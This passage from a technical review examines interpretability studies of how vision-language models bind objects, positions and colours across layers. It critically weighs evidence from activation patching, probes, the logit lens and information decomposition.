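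The binding and relay heads occupy overlapping layers, so a layer-by-layer curve might not separate them. One step can therefore depend on an earlier one even if the curve has no distinct peaks, and distinct peaks would not be enough to show dependence.

In a version with several matching panels, Gandikota and colleagues copied the state at the comma after a written letter from one run into another. When they did this at layers 20 and 21, the model continued from the copied place in the strip in about 98% of pairs. The choice of the next panel therefore depends on a record of how far the model has got through the list.

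Both tasks concern only the picture and the question, with no accompanying text to supply facts, and the other panels are mainly distractors. These results therefore don't show how a model combines an object with its context.

### Position before colour

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, found a similar dependence in Qwen2-VL-7B. They showed it three coloured squares and asked, for example, for the colour of the square to the left of another. They then patched in activations from a different run at the answer position. This had no effect up to layer 19. At layers 20 to 22, the model named the colour in its own picture at the location of the other run's answer, so it must have used the copied location to read its own picture. From layer 23, it named the other run's colour. Four other models gave consistent results.

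In the same model, *Visual symbolic mechanisms* traces position to attention heads mainly in layers 18 to 21, and the retrieval of colour and shape to heads mainly in layers 21 to 27. It also repairs the earlier step instead of breaking it. When objects in a grid share colours and shapes, the model describes the grid less accurately and its position signal is weaker. Replacing the answer position's state at layer 18 with an average from easier grids with the same target position raised accuracy from 89% to 94% on three-by-three grids and from 59% to 70% on four-by-four grids, closing about half of the gap to the easier grids. Averaging removes most information about particular objects, so the gain probably comes from a clearer position signal.

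The source of this signal makes it harder to divide tokens into object and context. Cui and colleagues swapped position information between the left and right squares while keeping the colours the same. Swapping only the squares' own visual tokens did not reliably change the answer, but including the surrounding strips of background did, at every layer up to 24. A researcher who counted the background as context would find that the answer depends heavily on context, although the relevant information in those background tokens is the object's position.

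The decoder can also compute positions itself. When Cui and colleagues removed the position information supplied by the image encoder, accuracy fell but stayed above the one-third expected by chance. Patching only the squares' tokens now changed the answer at layers 11 to 20. The usual test had missed this route because the encoder's position information was still available. If patching an earlier step doesn't change the answer, that is therefore only weak evidence that the later step doesn't depend on it.

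Patching one layer at a time could also miss a step if its information is spread over neighbouring layers. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* checked for this in Qwen3-VL-4B by patching three layers at a time, and found the same pattern as with single layers. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) patched individual attention heads at the last text position and found a clear effect in only one of three models, InternVL3. The head responsible gave 96% of its attention to its own position, so it is very unlikely to be what brings in information from an object or its context.

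### Matching labels in the sphere task

Saravanan and colleagues used LLaVA-OneVision-7B to test the binding account of the sphere task, in which the model matches an object's label with an item's. They estimated the difference between the first and second objects' labels from average activations, then used it to swap the labels. They did the same for the items and the colour words.

| Labels swapped | Accuracy for the first object | Accuracy for the second object |
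|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Objects | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Items | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Colour words | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Objects and items | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Random vectors of the same size had no effect. If the picture and the text contributed to the answer separately, swapping both sets of labels should make the model favor the wrong letter even more. Instead, the two changes cancel out, which suggests that the model compares the object's label with the item's.

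A second experiment is evidence against colour look-up. Saravanan and colleagues replaced an object's visual activations with those of an object of a different shape and colour from another picture, then asked about the new object. The model still chose the original object's item, even though the new object's colour did not match the text. Replacing the activations of the colour words also left the answers almost unchanged. This result is less conclusive because the item's tokens could already have taken up the colour from the words before them.

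These experiments show that the answer depends on a relation between object and context tokens, but matching two labels does not require processing one before the other. The researchers also replaced activations at all layers at once, so the results do not distinguish between layers.

### Naming an object and finding its edges

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) claim more explicitly that the steps have an order, with the model first identifying an object and then determining where its edges are. They tested InternVL3.5-8B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 on photographs of everyday scenes from COCO, a standard dataset. In one task the model listed the objects in the picture, and in the other it gave the coordinates of a box around a named object.

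They first replaced selected visual tokens with an average visual token before the decoder. The table compares replacing tokens that cover the object, tokens with the highest integrated gradients, and random tokens. The replaced tokens made up about 8% of the visual tokens in LLaVA. In InternVL, they made up 10 to 13% for the object tokens and 16% for the other two sets.

| Tokens replaced (accuracy, naming / locating) | LLaVA 7B | LLaVA 13B | InternVL3.5 8B |
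|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 / 35.3 | 65.3 / 47.0 | 83.3 / 72.6 |
| Object | 19.4 / 5.9 | 31.4 / 7.4 | 33.2 / 11.3 |
| Highest gradients | 44.0 / 15.8 | 49.2 / 13.1 | 71.0 / 16.2 |
| Random | 56.6 / 35.1 | 63.9 / 45.3 | 83.0 / 70.5 |

The study's supplement repeats the comparison on Pascal VOC, another set of photographs. LLaVA 7B's naming accuracy fell from 73.41% to 31.37% without the object tokens, to 57.23% without the high-gradient tokens and to 72.96% without random tokens. In the two other models, removing the high-gradient tokens lowered locating accuracy almost as much as removing the object tokens. InternVL's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 26.4% without the object tokens and to 27.0% without the high-gradient tokens. Perhaps a model can name an object from any part that remains but needs to see all its edges to draw a correct box.

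The researchers kept only objects that the models no longer reported once an image editor had painted them out, so the selection of COCO photographs favoured the object's location, as in Neo and colleagues' experiment. LLaVA 7B named only 58% of the objects they kept, so the filter presumably used a different prompt from the final test.

The predicted boxes depend on which positions hold object tokens. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues copied object tokens into the surrounding positions, the boxes grew to match. When they shuffled the tokens within the object, LLaVA's locating accuracy fell by less than two points, but InternVL's fell from 72.6% to 37.7%. Their conclusion that the arrangement of these tokens matters little therefore holds for LLaVA but not for InternVL.

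To find the attention heads involved, they used 50 photographs with and without the object. They copied one head's activations at a time from the run with the object into the run without it, and computed

$$\mathrm{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{without}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{without}} - P_{\text{with}}}$$

Here $P$ is perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the correct answer a lower probability. If perplexity is 10 without the object and 2 with it, a head that lowers it to 6 has a mediation fraction of 0.5. Nearly all heads scored close to zero. The exceptions were mostly in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA and 16 to 22 in InternVL. These ranges are closer as a share of model depth, at about 34 to 50% for LLaVA 7B and 44 to 61% for InternVL.

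The claim that naming comes before locating rests mainly on experiments that switched off attention heads. Zeroing the outputs of the heads most important for naming greatly reduced locating accuracy, while zeroing the same number of unimportant heads had little effect. Knockout experiments on groups of four layers also suggested that both tasks need the same early processing and that locating needs more afterwards.

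However, many heads serve both tasks. In LLaVA 7B, the 50 most important heads for naming and the 50 most important for locating have 20 in common. Two random sets of 50 from its 1,024 heads would share only two or three. Removing the naming heads therefore also removes many locating heads, so locating accuracy would fall even if neither task used the other's result.

The study also measured only locating accuracy in this experiment. If zeroing the locating heads harmed naming just as much, shared heads would explain the results better than an ordered process. The researchers zeroed heads without restoring anything afterwards. They could complete the test by zeroing heads that matter only for naming, checking whether the locating heads' outputs change, and restoring those outputs.

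### When text comes before the picture

*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) studied how text placed before the picture changes the visual tokens of objects in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. When a question came before the picture, a probe could predict from an object's visual tokens whether the question was about that object. Prompts that only described the objects did not have this effect.

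They then extracted this marker of relevance as a vector. Adding it to one object and removing it from another could make the model answer about the wrong object. This worked in 60% to nearly 100% of cases in Qwen, depending on the task, so the marker influences the answer.

In later layers, the colour and shape of the relevant object also became more pronounced in its visual tokens. When the researchers froze those tokens from a given layer onwards, the model favoured the correct colour or shape less strongly. They suggest that the middle layers identify the relevant object and later layers sharpen its features.

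That order is plausible, but the evidence for it comes only from timing. Song, Lepori and Pavlick tested how the marker and the later changes each affect the answer, but not whether the marker causes those changes. Freezing also stops every change to the object's tokens, not just the sharpening. Removing the marker and then measuring colour and shape information in later layers would directly test whether the sharpening depends on the marker.

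The result matters for attribution because text can change what object tokens contain. If the two sentences in the sphere task came before the picture, the sphere's visual tokens could encode the letter P. A late attribution peak for the object tokens might then reflect information from the text.

*Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) describes a related process in 14 models given several questions about the same picture. The earlier questions take in visual information, and the current question then draws on them and attends more to its own target. The study blocks the earlier questions' attention to the picture over a range of layers while leaving other routes open. It also tracks the current question's attention to its target. Because the earlier questions serve as context, this comes closer than most studies to testing whether context affects how a model finds an object.

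### Recognising an object too late

If a later step needs an earlier result, delaying that result should cause errors. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) propose in *Too Late to Recall* that such a delay explains why many multimodal models answer factual questions about a pictured object less accurately than their underlying language models do when given the object's name. They asked questions such as which country a pictured glacier is in, and kept only cases where the model had recognised the object. Eleven of 14 models did worse than their text-only counterparts.

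Their explanation is that language models retrieve facts about a named object in their early layers, but some multimodal models recognise a pictured object only after those layers. To test this, they copied early feed-forward outputs from the text-only model into three LLaVA models, using questions that the text-only model had answered correctly and the LLaVA models had not. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they patched at random positions.

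The difference supports the idea that the LLaVA models lack something the early layers normally provide. But the copied outputs may already contain the fact as well as the object's identity, so the experiment doesn't show whether copying them repaired the recognition that recall depends on or supplied the fact directly.

### The picture against prior knowledge

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied a case that looks more like competition than a sequence of steps. They showed LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B unusual pictures, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and asked for the next word after "The wolf is howling at the". The models' prior knowledge favours "moon", but the picture shows the sun.

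One experiment used the logit lens to select 20 heads that favoured the expected word and 20 that favoured the word matching the picture, mostly in the final layers. Strengthening the first group's attention to text and weakening the second group's attention to the picture raised LLaVA-NeXT's share of expected answers from 27% to 74%. The opposite change lowered it to 16%. Both groups therefore influence the answer, but these changes don't test whether either group uses the other's result, because two independent contributions to the same score would behave similarly.

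The heads that favoured the picture also located the conflicting evidence better than gradients did. LLaVA-NeXT's expected answers increased sharply after removal of the 10 to 30% of patches that these heads attended to most. Removing high-gradient patches had a smaller effect, and removing random patches had little effect. On 20 pictures, these heads in Gemma3 gave the conflicting object a median of 4.41 times as much attention per patch as the background. The ratio was 1.74 for gradients and 0.92 for random heads.

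Results varied widely between pictures, with the middle half of the heads' ratios running from 1.09 to 7.85. The gradient scores were only the sizes of the derivatives with respect to the visual input tokens. Ortu and colleagues did not compare their heads with gradient-weighted attention, which might have done better.

### What carries over to context and object tokens

| Source | Model | Proposed relation | Evidence for dependence |
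|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Find the panel, then read the letter | Strong, including restoration |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B and four others | Find the position, then read the colour | Strong, without restoring the later step |
| Saravanan and colleagues | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Match object and item labels | Strong for joint use, none for order |
| Schaumlöffel and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3.5 | Identify the object, then locate it | Suggestive, but many heads are shared |
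| Song, Lepori and Pavlick | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B | Mark the object, then sharpen its features | Timing only |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Three LLaVA models | Recognise the object, then recall a fact | Suggestive, but the patch may supply the fact |

Both results that establish an order involve finding a place in the picture and then reading what is there. They make it plausible that a model could also find an object's property and use it to search a text. The sphere task does combine a picture with a text, but it gives evidence of matching, not of order.

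Gandikota and colleagues' design could be adapted to test this. With three objects and three sentences, a researcher could choose two runs so that a copied colour, a copied label and a copied answer would each lead to a different letter. They would patch the word "sphere" in the question, note the model's letter, and then restore what the answer position originally read from the three sentences. If the patch produced the letter that matches the copied colour, and the restoration brought back the original letter, the model would be using the object's colour to search the text.

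## What can be read from the hidden states at each layer

Patching a colour into the word "sphere" makes sense only if the model stores the colour there at that layer. Researchers can check this by trying to read the colour from the word's hidden state. This can show what information is available at a layer, but not whether the answer depends on it, because reading the state doesn't change the computation.

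### Probes and the logit lens

Probes are small classifiers, usually linear, trained on hidden states. To train one for the sphere task, researchers would run the model on many pictures, record the vector $h$ at the word "sphere" after layer 12, and fit a score $w_c \cdot h + b_c$ for each colour $c$. If the right colour usually gets the highest score on new pictures, the colour is linearly decodable at that layer.

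Hidden states may contain information that a probe fails to find. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability* (2026) trained linear probes on the image encoders of two multimodal models, Molmo and mPLUG-Owl. The probes identified objects poorly from the encoder's averaged patches, but much better from the states after the module that connects the encoder to the decoder. The decoder receives the image only through the encoder, so the encoder must have held the information in a form that these probes couldn't decode.

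The same reasoning applies inside the decoder when the image comes first. Because of the causal mask, each layer computes the visual tokens only from the visual tokens in the layer below and a fixed opening text. Together, the visual tokens therefore can't gain information about the picture with depth, unless the model adds visual features at later layers. Without such additions, if a probe on these tokens becomes more accurate with depth, the information is becoming easier to read. At a text position, rising accuracy can also mean that information is arriving from the picture.

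The logit lens needs no training, but it can mislead because it uses the model's output layer and so treats every hidden state as a prediction of the next word. In one picture containing printed text, it gave "potato" for a patch showing the word "couch".

### Visual tokens resemble text from deeper layers

That example comes from *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), which instead compares visual tokens with the vectors of words in context. The researchers passed about three million captions through each language model and stored word vectors from eight of its layers. They then described a visual token at any layer by the words whose five stored vectors had the highest cosine similarity to it. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five fitted the marked region, a related concept or something elsewhere in the picture.

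On average across 15 models and all the layers studied, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable by this standard, compared with 24% using the logit lens. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B averaged between 55% and 62%. Both methods were judged by the same lenient standard of one match in five, so leniency doesn't explain the gap.

Visual tokens at the decoder's input were often most similar to text vectors from layer 8 or 16, rather than from the first layer. This helps explain why *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) found unrelated strings when it compared visual tokens at the input with the model's list of word vectors, although the words it read from the same tokens at the output were often relevant. The paper concluded that the language model translates visual tokens into text, but Krojer and colleagues' results suggest that the tokens were meaningful from the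 start and that the word list, which contains words without context, was the wrong comparison.

Two other studies support this. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) generated images to match the internal representations of words in Gemma 3 4B, and got recognisable animals, celebrations and seasons from layer 1. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that the informative visual tokens have vector lengths typical of middle layers, and concluded that they could be fed directly into those layers. It also classed about 40% of visual tokens as carrying no information specific to the image.

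The same layer can therefore correspond to different stages of processing for different tokens. At layer 1, the hidden states of the sphere's visual tokens may already resemble that of the word "green" in a sentence about a ball, while the hidden state of the word "sphere" in the question contains little information from the surrounding words. If the image influences the answer in early decoder layers, the model isn't necessarily doing low-level visual processing there. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the readable tokens affect the answer.

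### Three ways of changing the prompt

Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, used probes to divide the layers into stages. They showed models photographs of dogs with the question "Does this image show an animal?" and an instruction to answer yes or no. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to identify the breed from the hidden state at the answer position. They then kept the probes fixed and changed the prompt in three ways.

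A lexical change replaced "image" with "picture" or "show" with "feature". A semantic change replaced "animal" with, for example, "plane", so the right answer became no. A format change asked for 1 or 0 instead of yes or no. The experiment included only examples that the model answered as expected under both prompts.

| Stage | Sign in the accuracy curves | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | Qwen2-VL-7B (28 layers) |
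|---|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | Rewording has little effect | 1–4 | 1 |
| Lexical integration | Rewording lowers accuracy | 5–11 | 2–10 |
| Semantic reasoning | Accuracy rises under the new answer format | 12–15 | 10–20 |
| Answer decoding | Accuracy falls under the new format (LLaVA), or recovers under rewording but not under the semantic change (Qwen) | 16 onwards | 21–28 |

Yu and Lee chose these boundaries by looking at the curves, without a statistical rule. They end LLaVA's integration stage at layer 11 in one part of the paper and at layer 13 in another. Replacing "show" with "feature" lowered accuracy by about 40% at layer 13, which is within the range they assign to reasoning.

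A simpler explanation than integration is that the new wording shifts every state by the same amount, which can also lower accuracy. Suppose a probe separates two breeds by whether a number is above zero, and the breeds have values of −1 and +1. If the new wording adds 1.5 to every state, the values become 0.5 and 2.5. The probe assigns every dog to the second breed and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although the breeds are as easy to separate as before. Training a new probe for each prompt would show whether the breed information had changed or only shifted.

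The breed also doesn't matter to the question, since any dog is an animal. The curves may show which layers' answer-position states are affected by wording, but they can't show where the model detects an animal in the picture. In the first few layers, rewording may have little effect because not much information from the question has reached the answer position yet.

LLaVA-NeXT with a LLaMA-3 language model gave curves much like those of LLaVA-1.5, although it uses up to four times as many visual tokens. Yu and Lee attribute Qwen2-VL's different boundaries to the architecture of its language model. But Qwen2-VL also has a different image encoder, training data and number of layers, so comparing three models can't show which difference is responsible.

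### Splitting information between picture and text

A probe reads one state at a time. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, instead estimate how much visual and question tokens reveal about the answer separately and together. They use partial information decomposition, which splits the total into four parts:

$$I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

Here $X_V$ and $X_L$ are the average hidden states of the visual tokens and the question tokens at one layer, and $Y$ is the answer. $R$ is information that both $X_V$ and $X_L$ contain, $U_V$ is information that only $X_V$ contains, $U_L$ is information that only $X_L$ contains, and $S$, called synergy, is information available only from the two together.

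In the sphere task, suppose P and I are equally likely, so the answer carries one bit of information. At the input, the letter can be determined only from the picture and text together, so $S$ is one bit and the other terms are zero. Once a text position has combined the two, the text states alone are enough to determine the letter, and the same bit counts as $U_L$. A model that has combined picture and text should therefore have a high $U_L$ in late layers.

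In LLaVA-1.5-7B, on six types of questions about photographs, $U_V$ was highest at layers 0 to 1 and then declined. $U_L$ usually dipped around layer 13, rose sharply from about layer 19 and made up roughly 82% of the total at the end. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model moves visual evidence into its language representations instead of fusing the two. They report final synergy below 2%, but their table gives 1.28 of 22.28 bits, or about 6%. No question type in the table is below 2%.

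The estimates depend on a series of approximations. Wu and colleagues average the tokens, reduce the number of dimensions, make the result roughly Gaussian, and then apply formulas for Gaussian variables. They rightly advise caution about the absolute values. For questions about spatial relations, the total is about 20 bits, enough to distinguish a million equally likely answers, but a set of 1,000 questions can have at most 1,000 different answers, or about 10 bits.

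Their formula for redundancy raises another problem. It sets $R$ to the smaller of the amounts of information that the picture and the question provide separately, so at least one of $U_V$ and $U_L$ must be zero, but their table has both above zero for five of the six question types. The published values may average several estimates, or they may come from a different formula.

Wu and colleagues' knockout experiment is a better test of the interpretation. They blocked the flow from the image to the question tokens at every layer of LLaVA-1.6-7B, whose curves were otherwise very similar. If $U_L$ consisted mostly of visual evidence that had moved into the question tokens, it should have collapsed, but it changed by between −3% and +10%. They interpret the increases as compensation, but question tokens cut off from the image have no visual evidence to compensate with. $U_L$ probably measures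 mostly something else, such as what the wording of the question reveals about the answer. The evidence that question tokens relay visual information comes from experiments that measured how blocking affected the answers.

### Models without an image encoder

In most models, an encoder analyses the picture before the decoder's first layer. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, studied Gemma-4 12B and Inkling-Small, which feed patches of pixels almost directly into the decoder.

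Harwath and colleagues showed the models 797 photographs, each with no caption, a matching caption or one of 60 mismatched captions, and placed the text before the image so that the image tokens could attend to it. They compared the image tokens' states using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of vectors have the same arrangement. In Gemma-4 12B, similarity stayed close to 1 until layer 12 of 48 and then dropped rapidly. They say that cross-modal influence begins in the middle layers, although layer 12 is only a quarter of the way through. In Inkling-Small, image tokens became slightly sensitive to the text at layer 10 and changed little after that.

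They also processed the text, picture and sound for each question separately through the early layers and merged them afterwards. On questions written to require both the picture and the sound, accuracy was the same as with joint processing. This is stronger evidence than the similarity curves because it shows that the models don't need early exchange between modalities for this task.

High similarity doesn't rule out an important effect of text on image tokens. In Song, Lepori and Pavlick's experiments, adding a single vector to an object's visual tokens could redirect the answer to that object, and a measure of overall arrangement could easily miss such a change. The curves also cover only the effect of text on image tokens, so they don't show when image information reaches the text tokens.

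Comparisons of depth have to allow for this difference in design. If the first 12 layers of Gemma-4 12B act as an encoder, its layer 12 corresponds roughly to the input of LLaVA's decoder. Object tokens could then peak later in Gemma-4 12B than in LLaVA even if both models used the object in the same way after that point.

### Evidence that the answer ignores

Veikherman and colleagues estimated that the evidence for the correct answer was present in most of the errors they studied. Their questions were about the colour, material or shape of an object in a photograph. Their probe applies the logit lens to the object's visual tokens and counts how many competing values, such as "red" and "blue", rank below the correct one. A classifier then combines the counts from all layers.

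Such a probe can report evidence that isn't there, so they derived a lower bound on the share $\mu$ of errors in which the evidence is present:

$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{P(\text{probe finds nothing})}{P(\text{probe finds nothing after noise covers the object})}$$

In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the probe detected no evidence in 15.6% of errors. The published bound, that evidence is present in at least 77.5% of errors, implies that the probe detected none in about 69% of them after the researchers added noise. They assume that the probe would detect none at least this often when the evidence is truly absent. If so, evidence is absent in at most $0.156/0.69$, or about 22.5%, of errors. The corresponding lower bound on presence for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is 61.0%.

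The bound leaves some doubt about what the probe reads. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability*, linear probes could read an object's usual colour from the decoder's states even when the picture was in greyscale. A probe could therefore find "yellow" because the model has recognised a banana, even without any evidence of that banana's colour.

Veikherman and colleagues also tested whether the model could use the evidence, by increasing attention from the text to the object at every layer. This corrected 25.2% of errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference suggests that the probe detects evidence the model can use. But most errors remained even in the first group, so insufficient attention to the object is probably only one of the causes.

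There was no single layer at which evidence became readable. In Qwen, evidence about material was strong in early layers, while evidence about colour rose sharply near the last layer. This late rise may be partly due to the logit lens, which decodes visual tokens poorly in the early layers of most models.

A forum post, *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens*, describes a similar case in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model reported a lamp in pictures without one, although its internal states contained readable information about the picture. The Jacobian lens averages over many inputs to estimate which words would become more likely, now or later, if a layer's state changed slightly. It therefore finds content that the model tends to express, which may not determine a particular answer.

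Reconstructing a picture from hidden states needs the same care as using a probe, though the result can seem more convincing. *Do You Remember?* (2026) trained an image generator to rebuild faces from a language model's states at the visual positions. The reconstructions seemed to preserve the outline of the face and the skin tone, but a control experiment showed that this structure came from what the generator had learned about faces in general, not from the hidden states.

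### Evidence that the model has already copied

Visual tokens can contain the decisive information and still have a low gradient score. If the colour has already been copied to the word "sphere" by layer 10, as in the knockout example, the visual tokens still represent a green sphere at layer 25, but attention to them no longer affects the answer. A probe and a gradient at layer 25 would give these same results if the model had ignored the colour altogether.

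| | Probe on visual tokens at layer 25 | Gradient score for them at layer 25 | Answer after recolouring the sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ignores the colour | Finds the colour | Near zero | Unchanged |
| "sphere" took the colour at layer 10 | Finds the colour | Near zero | Changes |

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* gave models an image of uniform noise and replaced the text tokens' states at all layers with those from a run on the real picture. The models could then recover the correct answer, even on tasks where they normally take the information directly from the visual tokens. When the image was intact but showed something else, the replaced text states did not override it. Text positions can therefore hold enough visual information to answer a question while contributing little to the answer, so their gradient scores could also be low.

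*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) measured how the balance between image and text positions shifts with depth in a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. It replaced the hidden states at image positions, text positions or both with states from another run, and scored how much more states from a matching run helped than states from other runs. The score for image positions was 0.960 at the input and 0.374 at block 24. Replacing text positions did not help in the earliest blocks, but scored 0.364 at block 24. Replacing both at block 24 scored 0.879.

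As with attribution patching, the set-up guarantees this order, so the scores at block 24 are more informative. They suggest that by then the text positions held part of what the model needed, but it still had to read another part from the image positions. A late peak at text positions can therefore come from the picture, so it is weak evidence that the model is using the accompanying text at that depth.

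### Different depths in the same model

Results for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B show how much the layer depends on the method.

| Model | Method | Result | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Comparison with text in context (Krojer and colleagues) | Many visual tokens match fitting words | Throughout |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Information decomposition (Wu and colleagues) | Vision-only information is highest | 0–1 |
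| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Probe at the answer position (Yu and Lee) | Rewording lowers accuracy | 5–13 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Attention knockout (Neo and colleagues) | Answer position needs the object's tokens | 15–24 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Information decomposition (Wu and colleagues) | Language-only information rises | From about 19 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Probe at the answer position (Yu and Lee) | Rewording lowers accuracy | 2–10 |
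| Qwen2-VL-7B | Activation patching (Cui and colleagues) | Answer position carries a location | 20–22 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Activation patching (Cui and colleagues) | Answer position carries a colour | From 23 |

The table has no gradient row because no known study has computed a gradient curve for object tokens in either model. It has no attention row because the clearest attention curve for objects, from Chen and colleagues, is an average over 26 models. That curve peaks at middle-to-late depth, closer to the knockout result than to the probe results.

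In LLaVA, the visual tokens are readable from the input onward, but the answer position depends on the object's visual tokens mainly at layers 15 to 24. These results are compatible because the first concerns where information is stored and the second concerns when it reaches the answer position. The probe result falls between them, but it identifies the layers where rewording shifts the answer position's state, which may not be the layers where information about the object arrives. The late rise in language-only information doesn't show when object information arrives either, since in LLaVA-1.6 language-only information hardly fell when the question tokens lost access to the picture.

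The disagreement about Qwen2-VL is more serious. Yu and Lee assign layers 21 to 28 to answer decoding. But in Cui and colleagues' task with coloured squares, the answer position at layers 20 to 22 carried only a location, and the model still had to read the colour at that location. At least some of the "decoding" layers were therefore still taking information from the picture. Yu and Lee's question, whether a photograph shows an animal, may not require this second reading, so their boundary could be right for that question but not for one that needs two steps.
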